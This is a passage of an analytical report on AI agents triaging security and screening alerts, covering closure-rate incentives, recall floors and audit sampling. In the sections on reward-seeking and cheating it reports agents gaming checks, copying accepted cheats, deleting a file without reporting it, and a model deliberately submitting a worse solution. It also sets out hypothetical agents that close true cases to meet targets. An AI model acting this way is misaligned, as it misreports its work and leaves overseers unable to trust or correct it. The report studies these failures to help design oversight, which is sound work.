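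The time lost by waiting depends on how much time an early verdict saves, and results differ across studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI assistance cut the average time to read a brain scan from 179 seconds to 136. But in *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, the two radiologists' median times rose with AI, from 107 seconds to 122 and from 89 to 103. Bono found no clear difference in total time. In *Who Goes First?*, making a provisional diagnosis did not lengthen the task.

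For the invented organization, recording a first judgment might take 20 seconds per case. Over 450 cases, that is two and a half hours a day, enough time for 15 reviews. Giving up an early verdict could lose the team more reviews than that. If an early verdict saved as much time as in the first aneurysm study, the team could read about 590 cases a day instead of 450.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened for breast cancer in Germany. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used an AI system. The system tagged the least suspicious scans "normal" before anyone read them, and radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on these, compared with 30 seconds on scans with no tag. If the system rated a scan highly suspicious, it showed nothing until the radiologist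 had finished, then raised an alert only if the radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious. The alert marked the area to check again.

Radiologists saw this late alert on 2,233 examinations and accepted it on 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The median reading time for these examinations was 99 seconds. Even if the alert caused all of the extra time, it affected fewer than 1% of all examinations, so it added less than a second per examination on average. The radiologists chose when to use the system, and nobody tested the late alert against an early one, so the study doesn't show that the timing produced the benefit.

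A triage team can copy the late alert, where the reviewer judges the case from the evidence and the software shows the agent's view only if the two disagree. The early "normal" tag is riskier to copy, because a false "harmless" verdict is the kind of error that misled the analysts in Bono's trial. The tag is best kept for classes of cases that the organization would be willing to close automatically.

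### One click at Elastic

Elastic, a software company, reports that the share of correct AI verdicts in its own security team's work rose from 60% to 92% without a change of model. The team gave its agents more context, including the investigation guide for each detection rule, personnel data, and analysts' reasons for closing cases from the same rule over the past 30 days. Analysts now clear most alerts with a single click in the messaging app Slack. A button labeled "Close Case: AI Correct" assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes and closes it. Elastic sells the software that runs this process, so it benefits from a good result.

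The 92% is the share of cases in which the agent's verdict matched the analyst's reason for closing. Analysts see the verdict before they choose that reason, so the measure rises when the agent improves and also when analysts check less:

measured correctness = true correctness + (share of verdicts that are wrong × share of wrong verdicts that analysts accept)

An agent that was right 84% of the time would score 92% if analysts accepted half of its mistakes. The extra context probably improved the agents, but the published figure isn't enough to tell by how much. Elastic also doesn't report a separate score for real attacks, so the overall score, like closure accuracy, could be high even if the agent missed most of them.

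A mistake that a reviewer accepts can also affect later cases. One of Elastic's agents is instructed to treat the analyst's chosen reason as the truth when it looks for patterns in past cases. If an analyst accepts a wrong "harmless" verdict without checking it, that verdict becomes a precedent for similar alerts over the next 30 days.

When the agents were wrong 40% of the time, Elastic's analysts stopped reading their summaries and investigated for themselves. People have less reason to check an agent that is usually right, so its remaining mistakes may be more likely to get through. The summary format adds to the risk because the agents are told to write one or two sentences with "no hedging" for an analyst who has five seconds.

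Other parts of Elastic's design are well suited to careful review. In a second account of its system, Elastic describes specialist agents that collect facts but are not allowed to say whether the activity is malicious, so that one specialist's interpretation doesn't bias the final decision. The case file contains the original alert, the background searches, a report from each specialist and a timeline. A final agent adds its verdict, which the software puts at the top, so the analyst sees it before any of the facts. Moving the verdict below the evidence would take very little work.

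A click shows that a person had the chance to object. To learn whether reviewers use that chance, a team can log how long each one had the case open and whether they looked at the source records. It can also plant a few cases whose verdicts it knows are wrong, as Bono did, or have a second person review some cases without seeing the verdict. If most clicks come within five seconds, the team should count those cases as automatic closures. Closing cases this way may be acceptable when they are well explained and in a low-risk class, but the organization shouldn't tell a regulator that a person reviewed them.

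### Sending too much

An agent can avoid blame for wrong closures by escalating almost everything, but reviewers may then miss more true cases. Suppose the invented organization's agent sends 950 cases a day instead of 450, and the extra 500 include 12 true ones. Recall rises from 80% to 92%, but the reviewers still have 75 hours, so each case gets less than five minutes instead of ten. If they recognize 90% of true cases in ten minutes and 60% in five, they now find about 55 a day, down from 72. To find more than before, they would have to recognize at least 79% of true cases in the shorter time.

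In the German screening data, the yield of extra reviews varied widely. The late alert led to one cancer diagnosis for every 11 times that radiologists saw it. Another 8,032 examinations that the AI had tagged "normal" went to a consensus conference, where at least two readers and a head radiologist discuss the scan. Doctors called back 1,905 of these women for more tests and found 20 cancers, one for every 402 conferences. The other 1,885 women went through the worry of a call-back and were not found to have cancer.

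Over-escalation is harder to control when the reviewers work for someone else. In February 2026, US child-abuse investigators said that Meta's AI was flooding them with "junk" tips. Their complaint doesn't show what share of the tips was useless, and a platform has good reason to report even weak signs that a child is in danger. But sending one more tip takes a platform almost no effort, while investigators have to open it to find out whether it is useful, and a child in real danger may wait longer as a result.

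Inside one organization, a manager can see both the agent's output and the reviewers' backlog, and can raise the cutoff. A platform that sends tips to outside investigators needs an agreement with them to coordinate this. The platform should merge tips about the same person, attach the original evidence and a calibrated probability to each, and ask the investigators which ones were useful. If one kind of tip almost never helps, the two sides can agree to hold those tips back until more evidence arrives, unless the law requires the platform to report them.

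## When the closure rate becomes the goal

Reviewers complain when an agent sends them too many cases, as the child-abuse investigators did about Meta, but nobody complains when it closes a true case, because nobody sees that case. If managers also judge the agent mainly by how many cases it closes, nearly all the pressure on it is to close more.

### Good closure figures with falling recall

The first two rows of the table compare an agent that closes everything unread with the invented organization's ranking agent. The third row shows the ranking agent after someone switches on a noisy detection rule, which doubles the number of flagged cases without adding any true ones. The new false alarms push 20 more true cases out of the top 450.

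| | Flagged cases | Closure rate | Closure accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes everything | 10,000 | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Ranks cases | 10,000 | 95% | 99.8% | 80% |
| Ranks cases, noisy new rule | 20,000 | 97.5% | 99.8% | 60% |

Under the new rule, the team catches 60 true cases a day instead of 80. The closure rate has gone up and closure accuracy hasn't changed, so a manager who saw only those two figures would think the agent had handled twice the work well.

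The arithmetic behind this is short:

share of closures that are wrong = base rate × missed share ÷ share of cases closed

In the second row, that is 1% × 20% ÷ 95%, or about 0.2%. In the third, the missed share is doubled and the base rate is halved, so the result is the same. At the 0.01% base rate that Yang and colleagues measured, an agent that closed every case would be right 99.99% of the time.

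A strict-sounding target doesn't help much. If the organization in the second row required 99.5% closure accuracy, the agent could close 47 of the 100 true cases and still meet it.

### How the pressure reaches the agent

The focus on closure rate usually starts with people. Managers can count closures every evening, while a missed case may surface months later or never, so they tend to set staff targets for backlogs and closing times. Vendors have a similar incentive if their contracts promise to close a certain share of alerts. Even when a vendor publishes an accuracy figure, it may combine harmless cases and attacks, as Elastic did with its 92%.

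A closure target can then end up in the agent's instructions. Suppose the prompt tells the agent to close at least 95% of each day's 10,000 cases, which leaves room for 500 escalations. If a large attack produces 700 true cases one day, the agent has to close at least 200 of them to meet the target.

Softer goals can have the same effect. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) tested several ways of improving a triage agent's written instructions, using alerts from a large company's security center. One of them, GEPA, has a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions in response to the agent's mistakes, and in this test its goal was accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right. Compared with an agent that had no special instructions, GEPA raised accuracy and lowered recall on later alerts of all four kinds tested. On alerts about stolen passwords, accuracy rose from 54.7% to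 87.3% while recall fell from 82.7% to 49.0%. An agent that closed all of those alerts would also have been 87.3% accurate, because 131 of the 150 were harmless.

Training rewards are harder to get right than they look. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a developer gives the agent one point for each correct closure, takes away ten for each true case it closes, and gives nothing for a case it escalates or leaves open. The hypothetical agent had found 8,595 cases harmless and could not settle another 955. It has three obvious policies under this reward.

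| Policy | Cases closed | True cases among them | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close everything | 10,000 | 100 | 8,900 |
| Close every case outside the top 450 | 9,550 | 20 | 9,330 |
| Close only the cases found harmless | 8,595 | 5 | 8,540 |

The most careful policy earns the fewest points, even compared with closing every case unread. Of the 955 unsettled cases, 15 are true and 940 are harmless, so leaving them all open scores better than closing them only if the penalty for a missed case is above about 63 points. To set that penalty, a developer would have to know the base rate of true cases among the unsettled ones, and would have to adjust the penalty whenever that rate changed.

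Rare cases also cause problems, even with a sensible penalty. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied models on toy tasks where a key usually opens a chest but the model occasionally has to switch to a hammer. When the switch came up often enough in training, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap between the original model and the best possible policy. When it was rare, training removed between a quarter and a half of the model's already small probability of using the hammer, because the model kept earning rewards with the key. Training could likewise make an agent less likely to escalate if 99 in 100 cases in its queue are harmless. Nobody ran the experiment on alerts, but the result is a reason to include a much higher share of harmful cases in training than the real queue contains, and to recalibrate the agent's probabilities afterward.

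Training can also spread habits that nobody meant to reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy model in which a trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, even though the reward ignored it. Short investigations might spread in the same way, since most of them end in correct closures. This is a guess about triage, and the paper's other tests used small language models on different tasks.

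The last route is the agent's own past decisions. Suppose the organization stores each confirmed case as "true" and each closed case as "harmless", including the 20 true cases a day that the agent misses. The only true cases in its records are then the 80 a day that reached a person. Recall calculated from these records will be 100%, and a model trained on them will repeat the agent's mistakes. AACT, the alert classifier from Turcotte and colleagues, has a guard against learning from its own closures, but a team that trains a model on its exported case history has no such guard.

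An agent can pick up old mistakes without any training if it reads past cases before deciding a new one. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents shared a record of earlier work, which included attempts to cheat an automated check. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, compared with 94% when it showed a cheat that had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labeled it as rejected. The experiments did not involve triage, but they suggest that a team should remove bad closures from the history its agent reads, because labeling them as wrong may not be enough.

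### U.S. Bank's alert caps

U.S. Bank, which was run by people using ordinary software and fixed rules, is an example of where this pressure can lead. The bank monitored its customers' transactions with a commercial program called Searchspace. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that enforces money-laundering rules, described what happened in its *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018).

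From at least 2009 until July 2014, the bank configured Searchspace to produce a set number of alerts each month. Searchspace ran 22 queries, or detection rules, and the bank capped alerts from the six that raised the most. It matched the caps to the number of alerts its staff could handle. For much of that time the bank had 25 to 30 investigators, and in 2012, with more than $340 billion in assets, it still had only 30. One employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts worked was "based solely on staffing levels" and called this a risk. In December 2009, the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work warned the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin", and in April 2010 asked to discuss hiring more. The compliance officer instead limited the monitoring to what the existing staff could handle.

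The bank could measure what it was missing. From 2007, it ran below-threshold tests, in which investigators reviewed a sample of alerts from just under the thresholds. In November 2011, its staff concluded that over the past year an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests had led to a suspicious activity report, the form banks use to tell the authorities about possible crime. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds so that investigators would see more cases, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012.

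A rate of 50% just under a cutoff is very high. Reviewers in the invented organization would have to read 64 of the waiting cases to find one true case, while U.S. Bank's investigators read about two for each one they reported. The rate applies only to cases close to the limit, not to everything the bank suppressed, and a report to the authorities is not proof of a crime. Even so, reviewing these cases would have been an excellent use of another investigator's time. About two years after the tests ended, an outside consultant sampled 68 accounts that had fallen below the limits and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them.

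Besides the caps, a 90-day rule also suppressed alerts. After an account set off an alert, the software could not raise another on that account for 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was, and even if the earlier alert had led to a report. A limited review of three queries in 2013 found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that the review classed as "productive". Some alerts that the software did raise also went unread. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, set off alerts about wire transfers, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

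The bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had warned it several times against basing the amount of monitoring on the size of its staff. Managers responded by hiding the caps. When new officials took over the program in 2012, their predecessors assured them that regulators knew about the monitoring practices and had at least tacitly approved them. The next year, employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the caps among the program's weaknesses, and the chief compliance officer removed those references. The checks on the software also lacked independence, because the employee who managed Searchspace wrote its validation reports and a colleague signed them after reading the text to see whether it made sense.

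After the caps ended, the bank reviewed several six-month periods and filed 1,528 late reports because of suppressed alerts, covering more than $318 million in suspicious activity. FinCEN concluded that a review of the remaining years would have turned up many more. In February 2018, it penalized the bank $185 million, which also covered other failings, including unmonitored money transfers by people who weren't customers and thousands of inaccurate reports on cash transactions. FinCEN later penalized Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him the caps made the system inadequate.

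An AI agent can make this kind of failure harder to catch. Anyone who opened Searchspace's settings could have read the caps. An agent under pressure to close cases can dismiss the same transactions one at a time, giving a plausible reason for each, without any limit appearing in its settings.

### Models that work for the score

Searchspace only followed its settings. A language model may also adjust its behavior to what it expects someone to reward, without being told to. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking and present a way to measure it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

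Researchers trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. One copy's documents described a company whose leadership prefers honesty, but whose grader, the process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that forced a choice between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and finishing the job. If a model doesn't act on what it believes about the grader, the two copies should behave alike.

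The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. With an earlier version, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. With a version from late in the run, the rates were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later model's honesty depended far more on what it thought would score well. These rates don't describe released models, which also get safety training.

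Højmark and colleagues argue that when nobody is grading such a model, nothing ties its behavior to what its developers want. This is troubling for triage because nobody grades the cases the agent closes. If the model has also learned from its prompt or feedback that managers count closures, it can pursue a higher count with little chance that anyone will catch its errors.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organizations present a mathematical framework for explaining why training spreads such traits. It splits the change in how common a trait is into separate training pressures that researchers can measure. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

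Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of test runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The uncertainty ranges are wide, so small differences between models mean little. In one scenario, which closely resembles clearing a queue, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

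None of the three is a study of alert triage, and a model that cheats in 0.8% of Gray Swan's runs may close true cases more or less often than that. They are still a reason not to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked about it afterward.

### A floor under recall

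An organization can keep the benefit of automatic closure without making it the goal. It maximizes closures only among policies that meet two conditions:

maximize the closure rate, provided that recall ≥ floor and escalated cases ≤ review capacity

The floor prevents an agent from closing every case, but an agent could still meet it by escalating every case. The capacity limit and the push for closures are therefore necessary too.

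The floor is most useful when no policy meets both conditions. Suppose the invented organization sets it at 90%. The top 450 cases contain 80 true ones and the top 950 contain 92, so the team would need to review up to 500 more cases a day, which would take about 83 hours it doesn't have. With a closure target, the agent would close those cases without anyone hearing of it. Because the floor is a written requirement, a manager has to respond when the team misses it, by adding reviewers, paying for a better ranking, or lowering the floor and signing the decision.

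A single recall floor for the whole queue isn't enough. If 90 of the 100 true cases are phishing emails and 10 are stolen administrator accounts, an agent can reach 80% recall by catching 80 phishing emails and no stolen accounts. Each kind of case that could do serious harm needs its own floor. Where true cases are too rare for anyone to measure recall, mandatory review is safer than a floor.

People whose targets don't depend on closures should measure recall. They need to draw a random sample of the cases due to be closed, have reviewers judge them without seeing the agent's verdict, and keep the reviewers' answers where the agent can't find them. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos in which the model got unauthorized access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if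 anyone checks".

Recall is a poor number to manage by. A daily random sample of 50 closures finds a missed case only about once in ten days, so an estimate of recall takes weeks and has a wide margin of error. The closure rate is exact and available every day, so it is still worth publishing as a description of the workload. It can also serve as a warning: if it jumps from 95% to 97.5% with no change in staffing, someone should find out why.

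The two figures should always appear together, including in vendor contracts. For the invented organization, a monthly report might read as follows, with a margin of error added for recall: "We closed 95% of cases. We estimate recall at 80%, based on 1,500 audited closures. We found 80 true cases a day." The count of true cases matters because a team can raise its recorded recall by switching off a detection rule. In the noisy-rule example, the report would have shown that recall fell to 60% while the closure rate improved.

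### REFINE's test of a recall floor

Chen and colleagues' own method, REFINE, sets the minimum share of threats caught at 100%. It produces a "skill", a document of at most a few thousand words with instructions for a triage agent on how to judge one kind of alert. A language model drafts the skill after studying 100 past alerts. REFINE then tests the draft on five alerts at a time, giving priority to threats it missed, and the model revises the text. If a new version catches fewer of the batch's threats, REFINE stops revising on that batch. It then takes the most accurate version that caught every threat in the batch, if there is one, and tests it on all 100 alerts. REFINE finally picks the most accurate version that caught every threat among the 100. If no version did, people keep handling that kind of alert.

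The floor changed which version REFINE chose in a run on the password-theft alerts. The most accurate version was right on 94 of the 100 alerts but missed one of the eight threats, so REFINE chose one that was right on 91 and missed none.

Chen and colleagues argue that penalizing missed threats, instead of setting a floor, works badly for written instructions. One edit in that run raised accuracy from 56% to 86% but cut recall from 100% to 75%. When single edits cause jumps that large, a small penalty lets the agent miss more threats to gain accuracy, while a large one makes it escalate everything.

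They then tested the finished skills on 150 later alerts of each kind. The table gives averages over three runs, and the closure shares are derived from the reported accuracy and recall.

| Kind of alert | Threats among later alerts | Recall, GEPA | Recall, REFINE | Harmless alerts closed, GEPA | Harmless alerts closed, REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 66 | 84.7% | 100% | 63% | 34% |
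| Suspicious programs | 60 | 49.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 76% |
| Password theft | 19 | 49.0% | 100% | 93% | 47% |
| Malware contacting its operators | 5 | 93.3% | 100% | 99% | 98% |

REFINE kept its recall at 100% in three of the four scenarios, but in exchange it closed fewer harmless alerts. On phishing emails, it closed about half as many as GEPA did. That is a real drawback for a team with more alerts than it can review, though a missed intrusion can do far more harm than the minutes lost to each harmless alert left open.

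On password theft, REFINE's accuracy fell from 90.7% on the past alerts to 53.7% on the later ones, mainly because most of the later harmless alerts came from programs that hadn't appeared before. The agent escalated many of them, which is safer than closing real threats. On suspicious programs, it made the more dangerous error, missing about 12 of 60 threats after catching every one in the past alerts. Meeting a floor on old cases therefore doesn't guarantee meeting it on new ones. To account for this, the design includes sampled checks of closed alerts after deployment, and a single missed threat triggers a rewrite from recent data.

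The perfect scores are based on few threats. An agent that catches only 80% of threats would still catch all five in the last row about one time in three. The past alerts included only eight or nine threats in two of the scenarios, and REFINE tries many versions, so a version could pass by luck.

A larger weakness is that Chen and colleagues treated the analysts' everyday decisions to dismiss or escalate as the correct answers. They did this deliberately because they wanted an agent that follows the company's standards. But if the analysts habitually dismissed some kind of real attack, REFINE would learn to dismiss it too, and its recall would still be 100%.

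## Estimating missed cases from a sample of closed ones

A recall floor is useful only if someone can measure recall, and an organization's ordinary records supply only one of the two counts needed. The invented organization can count the 80 true cases a day that reach its reviewers, but not the 20 it closes, except for the few that later come to light through a complaint or a break-in.

This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which people learn the truth about a case only if an earlier decision allows it. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named the problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, called verification bias. If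 doctors give the definitive test only to patients who already look ill, they will misjudge how accurate their first test is. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from child welfare, financial auditing and content moderation.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting the problem at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the AI system would have refused someone the loan officers had approved. But when the officers had refused someone the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. The data on those applicants are consistent with anything from all of them repaying to all of them defaulting. Leitão and colleagues point out that fraud teams have the same problem, because nobody can find out whether a purchase they declined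 would have been fraudulent.

Closed cases are easier to check than refused loans. An organization only has to review a closed case, whereas a lender can test its refusals only by lending money to people it expects to default.

A team can't estimate how many real cases it missed without opening some of the closed ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that results from reviewed cases, however many, put no limit on the number of missed ones. Imagine two queues with identical reviewed cases, where every closed case is harmless in the first queue and an attack in the second. A method that uses only the reviewed cases gives the same answer for both. To be right about the second queue, it must always allow for every closed case being an attack, which makes its answer useless.

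### What a month of checks can show

Each day the hypothetical organization randomly samples 50 of the 9,550 cases that the ranking didn't send to a person. Over 30 days, reviewers check 1,500 of 286,500 such cases. Suppose they find all 1,500 harmless.

If a share p of the pool is true, one random case has a chance of 1 − p of being harmless, and n random cases have a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of all being harmless. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

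(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. For 1,500 checks it gives 0.2%, or 573 cases in the pool. The ranking found 2,400 true cases in the same 30 days, so:

lowest plausible recall = found ÷ (found + upper bound on missed) = 2,400 ÷ 2,973 = 81%

Therefore, even if an audit finds no missed cases, triage may still have missed nearly one true case in five. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that small samples containing no missed items can misleadingly suggest perfect recall.

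The invented organization actually misses 600 cases a month, so its sample should contain about three of them. This table shows how the estimate of missed cases changes with the number found in the sample.

| True cases among 1,500 checked | Best estimate of missed cases | 95% upper bound on missed cases | Best estimate of recall | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 573 | 100% | 81% |
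| 1 | 191 | 905 | 93% | 73% |
| 2 | 382 | 1,200 | 86% | 67% |
| 3 | 573 | 1,480 | 81% | 62% |

When the sample contains three harmful cases, the best estimate is almost exactly right, but the organization can't rule out a recall of 62%. In about 4% of months, the sample would still contain only harmless cases and the bound of 573 would be slightly too low, which is within the 5% error rate that a 95% bound allows.

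Changes from one month to the next are hard to interpret. Even if the number of missed cases stayed the same, chance alone would produce six or more finds in about one month in ten, and six would suggest that the number had doubled. A manager should have reviewers check a larger sample before reacting to such a jump.

Choosing cases more cleverly can't reduce the work by much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that ruling out m or more missed cases in a pool of N takes a number of checks proportional to N ÷ m. Here that ratio is 286,500 ÷ 573, or 500, and the simple random sample uses three times that many checks. Their proof covers any audit that is valid whatever the pool contains, even one that uses earlier answers to choose each case. To also pass a pool with no missed cases 95% of the time, such an audit must open at least 450 cases on average. Halving the bound on missed cases takes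 about twice as many checks, whichever method the auditor uses.

### Perfect scores on a few true cases

The same reasoning applies when a developer tests an agent on cases already known to be true. If the agent catches all n of them, the 95% lower bound on its recall is 0.05^(1/n).

Among the sets of past alerts that Chen and colleagues used to tune REFINE's instructions, the smallest contained eight threats. Catching eight out of eight is compatible with a recall of only 69%. Even that figure is too generous, because REFINE chose its instructions using those same eight. The later alerts are a fairer test:

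| Kind of later alert | Threats, all caught | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|
| Malware contacting its operators | 5 | 55% |
| Password theft | 19 | 85% |
| Phishing emails | 66 | 96% |

So the three perfect scores provide very different amounts of evidence. It takes 29 threats without a miss to show that recall is at least 90%, and 59 to show that it is at least 95%.

The test cases must also be a fair sample of all true cases. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn against using only those reviewers found among the escalated cases, which the ranking had already put near the top.

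They also require the organization to settle on the agent and its cutoff before anyone looks at the audit results. If a manager changes the cutoff in response to the March audit, the March sample has been used to choose the new cutoff, and only a fresh sample can show how that cutoff performs.

### Elusion tests in legal discovery

Lawyers have sampled their discarded documents for years. In legal discovery, the parties to a lawsuit search large collections for relevant documents, often with software that selects which ones people should read. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant, which in triage terms is one minus closure accuracy. In an elusion test, the team reads a random sample of the unreviewed documents and uses the number of relevant ones in it to estimate how many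 relevant documents went unreviewed.

A sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on that number in the legal field, and *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that people quote the margin of error when they only mean a random sample of about 2,400.

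A margin of 2 points is wide for the invented organization, because 2% of its pool is 5,730 cases, more than twice as many as the ranking found all month. The standard margin is calculated for the worst case, in which about half of the documents are relevant, so it greatly understates the sample's precision when relevant documents are rare. If all 2,399 checked cases were harmless, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 358 missed cases and a recall of at least 87%. A team should report that calculation and leave out the standard margin.

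Recall can be low even when elusion is low and closure accuracy is high. In an example from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 1% of all items are relevant and an audit shows that the missed ones make up at most 0.5% of the collection, so recall could be as low as 50%.

A subtler mistake is to keep checking the estimate and stop as soon as it reaches the target. Lewis and colleagues show that this widely used rule overstates recall, because each check is another chance for a lucky result. If a team wants to find half of the relevant documents, it might track its progress with a random sample of ten relevant ones and stop when its search has found five of them. In the simple case Lewis and colleagues analyze, the team will on average have found only about 45% of all the relevant documents. A triage team makes a similar mistake if it repeats its audit until one passes, or tries one cutoff after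 another on the same sample. US courts have sanctioned parties that missed their stated targets.

### Checking some closures more heavily

Most of the checks in a simple random sample go to cases that look completely harmless. Stratified sampling divides the closed cases into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The organization can then check a larger share of the strata where it expects more missed cases.

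Suppose it divides the month's 286,500 cases by score and checks 750 in each group.

| Group | Cases | Checked | Chance of selection | True cases found | Estimated missed | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just under the cutoff | 30,000 | 750 | 1 in 40 | 12 | 480 | about 770 |
| Low scores | 256,500 | 750 | 1 in 342 | 0 | 0 | 1,026 |

To estimate the number of missed cases, the auditor weights each find by the inverse of its chance of selection. A case with a 1 in 40 chance represents 40 cases, so 12 such finds represent 480. Without the weights, the auditor would apply the raw rate of 0.8% (12 finds in 1,500 checks) to the whole pool and wrongly estimate 2,292 missed cases. Estimated recall would then be 51% instead of 83%.

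The weighted estimate can leave out missed cases with low scores. If 480 of the 600 cases the organization misses each month are just under the cutoff, the other 120 have low scores. A sample of 750 low-score cases contains none of those 120 about 70% of the time, and the estimate for that group is then zero. The upper bound still allows for them, because with no finds it is 3 ÷ 750 of the 256,500 low-score cases, or 1,026. If both groups were at their upper bounds, recall would be about 57%, which is lower than the 62% from a simple random sample with three finds. The even split measured the smaller group well, but it checked only half as many cases in the larger group as the rest of the month's budget would have allowed.

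An organization that wants to catch attacks should spend spare reviewer time on cases near the cutoff, where about one check in 63 finds a true case, compared with at most about one in 250 among the low scores. If it wants a better estimate of recall, it should draw more of the next sample from the low scores, because the number of missed cases there is less certain. That group could hold anywhere from none to about 1,000, while the group near the cutoff holds roughly 280 to 770.

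A standard rule in survey statistics gives each group a number of checks in proportion to:

size of group × √(share true × share harmless)

If the auditor guesses that the low-score group holds 120 true cases, the rule assigns that group about 900 of the next 1,500 checks. If the auditor assumes the worst, which is 1,026 true cases, the group gets about 1,200 checks. If none of those 1,200 checks finds a true case, the upper bound on true cases in the group falls to about 640.

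Every closed case needs some chance of being sampled, including cases that the software merged, capped or let expire, which are often missing from the auditor's list. A group that the auditor never samples has no sampling weight, so the only safe upper bound on its missed cases is the total number of cases in it.

### When the reviewer is wrong

All of these bounds assume that the reviewer's verdict is correct. When true cases are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false finds than real ones. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of harmless cases true, 1,500 checks from the whole pool will produce about 15 false finds and about 3 real ones. Counting all 18 as real would imply 3,438 missed cases and a recall of 41%. An error rate of 1% may well be optimistic. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts working without AI failed to clear 35% of the harmless emails.

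In principle the auditor can correct for this with arithmetic:

true share = (share called true − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of true cases recognized − false-alarm rate)

Reviewers found 18 apparent missed cases in the sample of 1,500, or 1.2%. If their false-alarm rate is exactly 1% and they recognize every true case, the corrected share is about 0.2%, or 579 missed cases, which is close to the true number. But the estimate doubles to about 1,155 if the false-alarm rate is 0.8% and falls to zero if it is 1.2%, and nobody knows a reviewer's error rate that precisely.

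A second review is more reliable, and for 18 cases it takes only three hours. If the second reviewer also independently misjudges 1% of harmless cases, the expected number of false finds drops from 15 to 0.15. But both reviewers may be misled by the same log entry, so the second should have more time or better access to records. The second reviewer also shouldn't know which cases are suspected misses. A simple way to hide this is to mix the 18 with 50 cases that the first reviewer called harmless.

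Second reviews of the finds cannot reveal true cases that the first reviewer overlooked. To estimate how often reviewers overlook true cases, the organization can slip cases it knows to be true into the audit. If reviewers recognize 40 out of 50, the auditor should divide the estimate of missed cases by 0.8. A sample in which reviewers found no true cases would then be consistent with up to 716 missed cases instead of 573, and the lowest plausible recall would fall from 81% to 77%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend their bound on missed cases in a similar way, provided the auditor knows the minimum share of true cases that reviewers recognize. Fifty planted cases give only a rough estimate of that minimum, and they are a fair test only if they are as hard to recognize as the cases the agent misses.

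### AACT's false-negative rate

The security company Sophos has run this kind of audit on a large scale. Its analysts watch many customers' networks. Its triage system, AACT, uses the analysts' past actions to estimate how likely they are to add a new alert to an investigation, and closes the alert if that probability is below a threshold.

In a May 2025 paper, Turcotte and colleagues report on six months of live use of AACT. It processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, or roughly 1.9 million. It sent analysts a sample of the alerts it would otherwise have closed, drawn equally from each alert category. The researchers calculated a false-negative rate of 1.36% from this sample.

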